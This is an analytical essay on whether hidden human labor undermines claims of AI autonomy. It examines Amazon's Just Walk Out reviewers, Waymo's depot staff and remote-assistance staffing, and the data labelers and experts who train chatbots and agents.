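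Whether hidden human work shows that an AI system is not autonomous depends on how the system would perform without the workers. If it did its task worse as soon as they stopped working, they were supplying part of its performance, and the size of the drop would indicate how large a part. Run-time labor can matter a great deal on this test. Training-time labor hardly matters, because the labelers have already finished their work on the current model, though next year's model might be worse without them.

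### Amazon's Just Walk Out

Just Walk Out is a checkout system that lets shoppers take goods from the shelves and leave. Cameras and weight sensors track what each shopper picks up, and Amazon charges the shopper and sends a receipt. In May 2023 the technology news site The Information reported that over 1,000 people in India were working on the system for Amazon in mid-2022, labeling images and videos to train the model and double-checking some transactions. Amazon disputed the exact number but acknowledged both kinds of work. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that reviewers handled about 700 of every 1,000 sales in mid-2022, when Amazon's target was 20 to 50. The 700 figure later became famous.

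Few people noticed the original report until April 2024, when Amazon said it was removing Just Walk Out from its Fresh grocery stores in the United States. Gizmodo then wrote that the cashiers "were simply moved off-site" and watched customers as they shopped. Pixel Envy's *Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Technology Is an Illusion* quotes that passage and asks how this was not basically a scam. The Information's *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature* complained that online media had spread and distorted a detail from a story nearly a year old. The complaint is reasonable, because the original report described two jobs and many retellings presented the checking as all that the 1,000 people did.

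Amazon (2024) called the reports untrue and said that its staff "don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts." In *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech* (Del Rey, 2024), Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, said that a person may check the video before the receipt goes out if the software is not confident enough about who took what. He said this happens for a very small percentage of receipts, but would not give the number. He agreed that Amazon had annotated "a significant portion" of early transactions in its large stores, though he thought 700 in 1,000 sounded high. He said the annotators were training the software, not producing receipts.

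Amazon's denial is narrower than it first looks, because a worker who checks a recording before the customer gets a receipt is doing run-time labor whether or not the video is live. But the critics also read too much into the 70%, since most reviews may only confirm the software's result. If reviewers changed one in ten of the 700 sales they looked at, the software alone would have got 70 of those wrong. That would be a bad error rate for a shop, but the reviewers would still be doing much less than a remote cashier who rings up every sale. And if some of the 700 were training examples, as Kumar suggested, the share of receipts that needed a person was lower still. Amazon has not given the most useful number, which would be the share of receipts that reviewers corrected before sending them.

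In 2022, Amazon's system was probably less automatic than shoppers believed. The best evidence is that reviewers were handling at least 14 times as many sales as the company's target. But "just someone in India" is still an exaggeration, and the figure is more than four years old.

The withdrawal from grocery stores is weaker evidence than it seemed. Kumar said that people doing a large weekly shop wanted to see a running total, and that smart carts would always cost less because the cost of Just Walk Out rises with a store's floor area. He had an interest in saying so, but neither reason has much to do with reviewers. Amazon has since decided to close its own Go and Fresh stores, but it reports that the system runs in more than 360 locations owned by other companies, up from about 140 in 2024. That growth shows that businesses want the product, but not how many people are checking the receipts.

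Scientific American uses Just Walk Out as an example of fauxtomation. Merchant does not appear to have written about Just Walk Out, so the exaggerated version of the story is probably not his.

### Waymo

Merchant raised the subject of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, in his newsletter of September 4, 2026, which accompanied his podcast episode on job forecasts. He wrote that AI executives had been predicting a jobs apocalypse "for three years now" and that AI was mostly making workers miserable instead of replacing tens of millions of them. He based this on the Glassdoor reviews he had discussed earlier that week. The newsletter therefore covers hidden work alongside his doubts about the forecasts, but the reason he gives for those doubts is how workers feel about AI.

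Four days earlier, Reist (2026) had published *Cleaning Up Poop*, an interview with a man who worked for the contractor Transdev at the San Francisco depots where Waymo's cars recharge, promising to reveal the "true superficiality" of Waymo's claims to autonomy. The man cleaned sensors and cabins, collected the cars' data on external drives, checked software updates and restarted cars that malfunctioned. *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026) describes the interview in detail in French. Waymo has also paid DoorDash couriers to close doors that passengers left ajar (Semafor, *Waymo foreshadows future jobs by paying delivery drivers to close car doors*, 2026).

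Little of this bears on autonomy. A taxi with a human driver also needs cleaning, and that doesn't mean the driver can't drive. The open door is a real limitation, since the car can't shut it and so can't leave for its next trip, but this is separate from the car's ability to find its way across town. Waymo isn't hiding these jobs either. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, told Burleigh (2026) of Fortune that the company will keep needing people as technicians and operators.

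One part of the depot worker's account does concern driving. Cars entering and leaving the lot often block each other, and each waits for the others to move. Waymo and Transdev discouraged staff from intervening, so that the cars would learn to clear the jams themselves, but workers intervened anyway when fifty cars were stuck and passersby were shouting threats. This run-time labor makes up for a failure of the driving system, even though it happens in a parking lot.

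Remote operation matters more, and it takes two forms. In remote driving, a person steers the car from a distance. In remote advice, the car requests help with a confusing situation, and a person looks at its camera feeds and answers or suggests a path. Waymo (2024) says that its software then evaluates the suggestion and stays in control of the driving. The company told Markey in February 2026 that it does not use remote driving. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) says that only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped car. Another copy of the same Reuters report, in Interaksyon, says that Waymo had never used this ability on American roads.

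The depot worker disagrees, saying that an operator in the Philippines can take control of a car when it is stuck in an emergency. Waymo does have two of its four remote centers there, but he never worked in one, and from a depot it might be hard to tell whether an operator is suggesting a path or driving the car. A letter to a senator is better evidence, though not proof.

Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that even advice can be part of driving. A person who tells the car what color a traffic light is has done some of the driver's job, and Koopman says this was part of a reported Waymo mishap. The newsletter Changing Lanes compares Waymo's staff with air traffic controllers, and contrasts them with the staff of Chinese companies such as Baidu and WeRide, who it says do drive cars remotely. Koopman is more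 persuasive about the traffic light, because a controller mostly tells pilots about things they can't see, whereas the light is in front of the car's own cameras. If the car needs a person to identify the color, it is not autonomous at that moment. How much this matters overall depends on how often it happens.

We can get a rough answer from the staffing figures. Waymo (2026) reported that, as of February 17, 2026, about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 cars. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, reportedly had 1.5 workers per car in 2023, and they stepped in every few miles. Guillaud cites the New York Times for this figure and treats it as evidence that such cars are not autonomous.

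Cruise's figure is 64 times Waymo's, but this doesn't mean Cruise depended on people 64 times as much, because the two figures count different things. Waymo's covers people on duty at one moment, while Cruise's appears to cover its whole operations staff, including people who were off shift or did other jobs. Keeping one seat filled for all 168 hours of the week takes about 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so Waymo would need roughly 294 agents to fill 70 seats. That is about 0.1 per car, a fifteenth of the Cruise figure. Some of the remaining gap could come from Cruise employees who never advised a car.

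By Waymo's own figures, seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours of attention a week, and the cars give more than 400,000 rides in that time. Even if the agents were never idle, each ride would get less than two minutes. That isn't enough time to steer a fifteen-minute trip across San Francisco, so remote driving can't be what makes the service work. The figures would have to be wrong by a large factor to change this conclusion.

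Knowing how often the cars request advice would help. Markey's office reports that he asked Waymo and six other companies 14 questions, including how often people intervene. In a summary, the office accuses the industry of "a stunning lack of transparency." It also says that the public largely did not know about these workers before February 2026. Waymo had described them on its website in May 2024, so the public's ignorance does not prove concealment.

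A robotaxi service that almost never needs human help can still depend on it seriously, because the service can fail across a whole city if all the cars need help at once. When a blackout knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars could treat each intersection as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm that this was safe. Stanford CIS, a law school center, discusses how cars can send more of these requests than people can handle, leaving robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. As an invented example, suppose a thousand cars each send a request that takes 30 seconds to answer. Seventy agents would need about seven minutes to answer them all, and by then the first cars would have reached the next dark light. Fireworks and traffic caused another large jam on July 4, 2026, when many cars ran out of battery.

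These failures matter more as the company grows. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars in 15 American cities meeting situations they are not prepared for. Fortune reported that California called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard" in November 2026 and took them off freeways. But that was a judgment about safety, and a car can drive entirely by itself and still be dangerous.

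### Chatbots and agents

People also taught the AI models behind chatbots and agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks). Krista Pawloski spent years doing this work on Mechanical Turk. In *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race* (2026), written for the magazine In These Times, she objects to calling AI artificial because it was "people like me that made it all possible."

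The hidden human work behind AI is a persuasive reason to give workers credit and better pay, but it doesn't show that AI is not autonomous. One of Pawloski's favorite jobs was helping to train AI to find brick kilns in satellite images, as part of an effort to track child labor. Once a model has learned to do that, it can search a million new images without her. The skill came partly from her, but the model performs the search, just as a surgeon performs an operation using skills learned from teachers.

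The two kinds of work also differ in how their costs grow. If reviewers check 700 of every 1,000 sales, a shop that doubles its sales needs twice as many reviews. Labeling a thousand photographs to train a model costs the same whether a company uses the model once or a billion times. Run-time labor therefore limits how far a product can spread in a way that training-time labor does not.

Hidden human work can't easily explain what models could do by late 2026. Agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. In September 2026, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Their computer-checked proof showed that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, an answer no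 data labeler could have supplied in advance.

Even this case involves a dispute about hidden human work, though the work was done by mathematicians. Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents deserve less credit for the idea, but they still had to turn it into a complete proof.

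Other evidence from 2026 shows that AI often needs people during a task. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, yet about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This is better evidence of limited autonomy than any number of data labelers, because it counts help given during the work. The help also isn't hidden, since it comes from the company's own engineers. But the 88% presumably includes both changes where an engineer corrected an agent once in a day's work and changes where an engineer rewrote half of the code, so agents could still be doing most of a long task alone.

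Amazon closed Mechanical Turk permanently on September 30, 2026, but The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that AI no longer needs people to train it. Amazon said only that it had made an assessment, and the market for labeled data has grown while the work moved to rivals such as Scale AI, Prolific and Mercor. A 2023 study also found that up to 46% of Mechanical Turk's workers were using AI to complete their tasks, so customers who paid for human judgment may have received AI output.

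The tasks that paid a few cents have given way to work like that at Mercor, which hires professionals to write training data, as The Verge reported in March 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) put the value of a two-year-old company matching Mercor's description at $10 billion, and The Information has reported that Mercor's growth relies on the biggest AI companies. Those companies would have little reason to pay for expert examples if their models could learn everything they needed without them.

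This spending is some reason to discount forecasts, though not the reason given in the original argument. Relying on professionals does not make today's models less capable than they look, but it may slow the arrival of future models if every new field needs its own experts to write examples before a model can work in it. A forecaster who expects AI to take over accounting next year should ask whether accountants have to teach it first, how long that would take, and whether the lessons carry over to the next profession. If they carry over well, the discount is small. A forecast for robotaxis depends on other evidence, chiefly whether requests for help per mile keep falling as the cars enter new cities.
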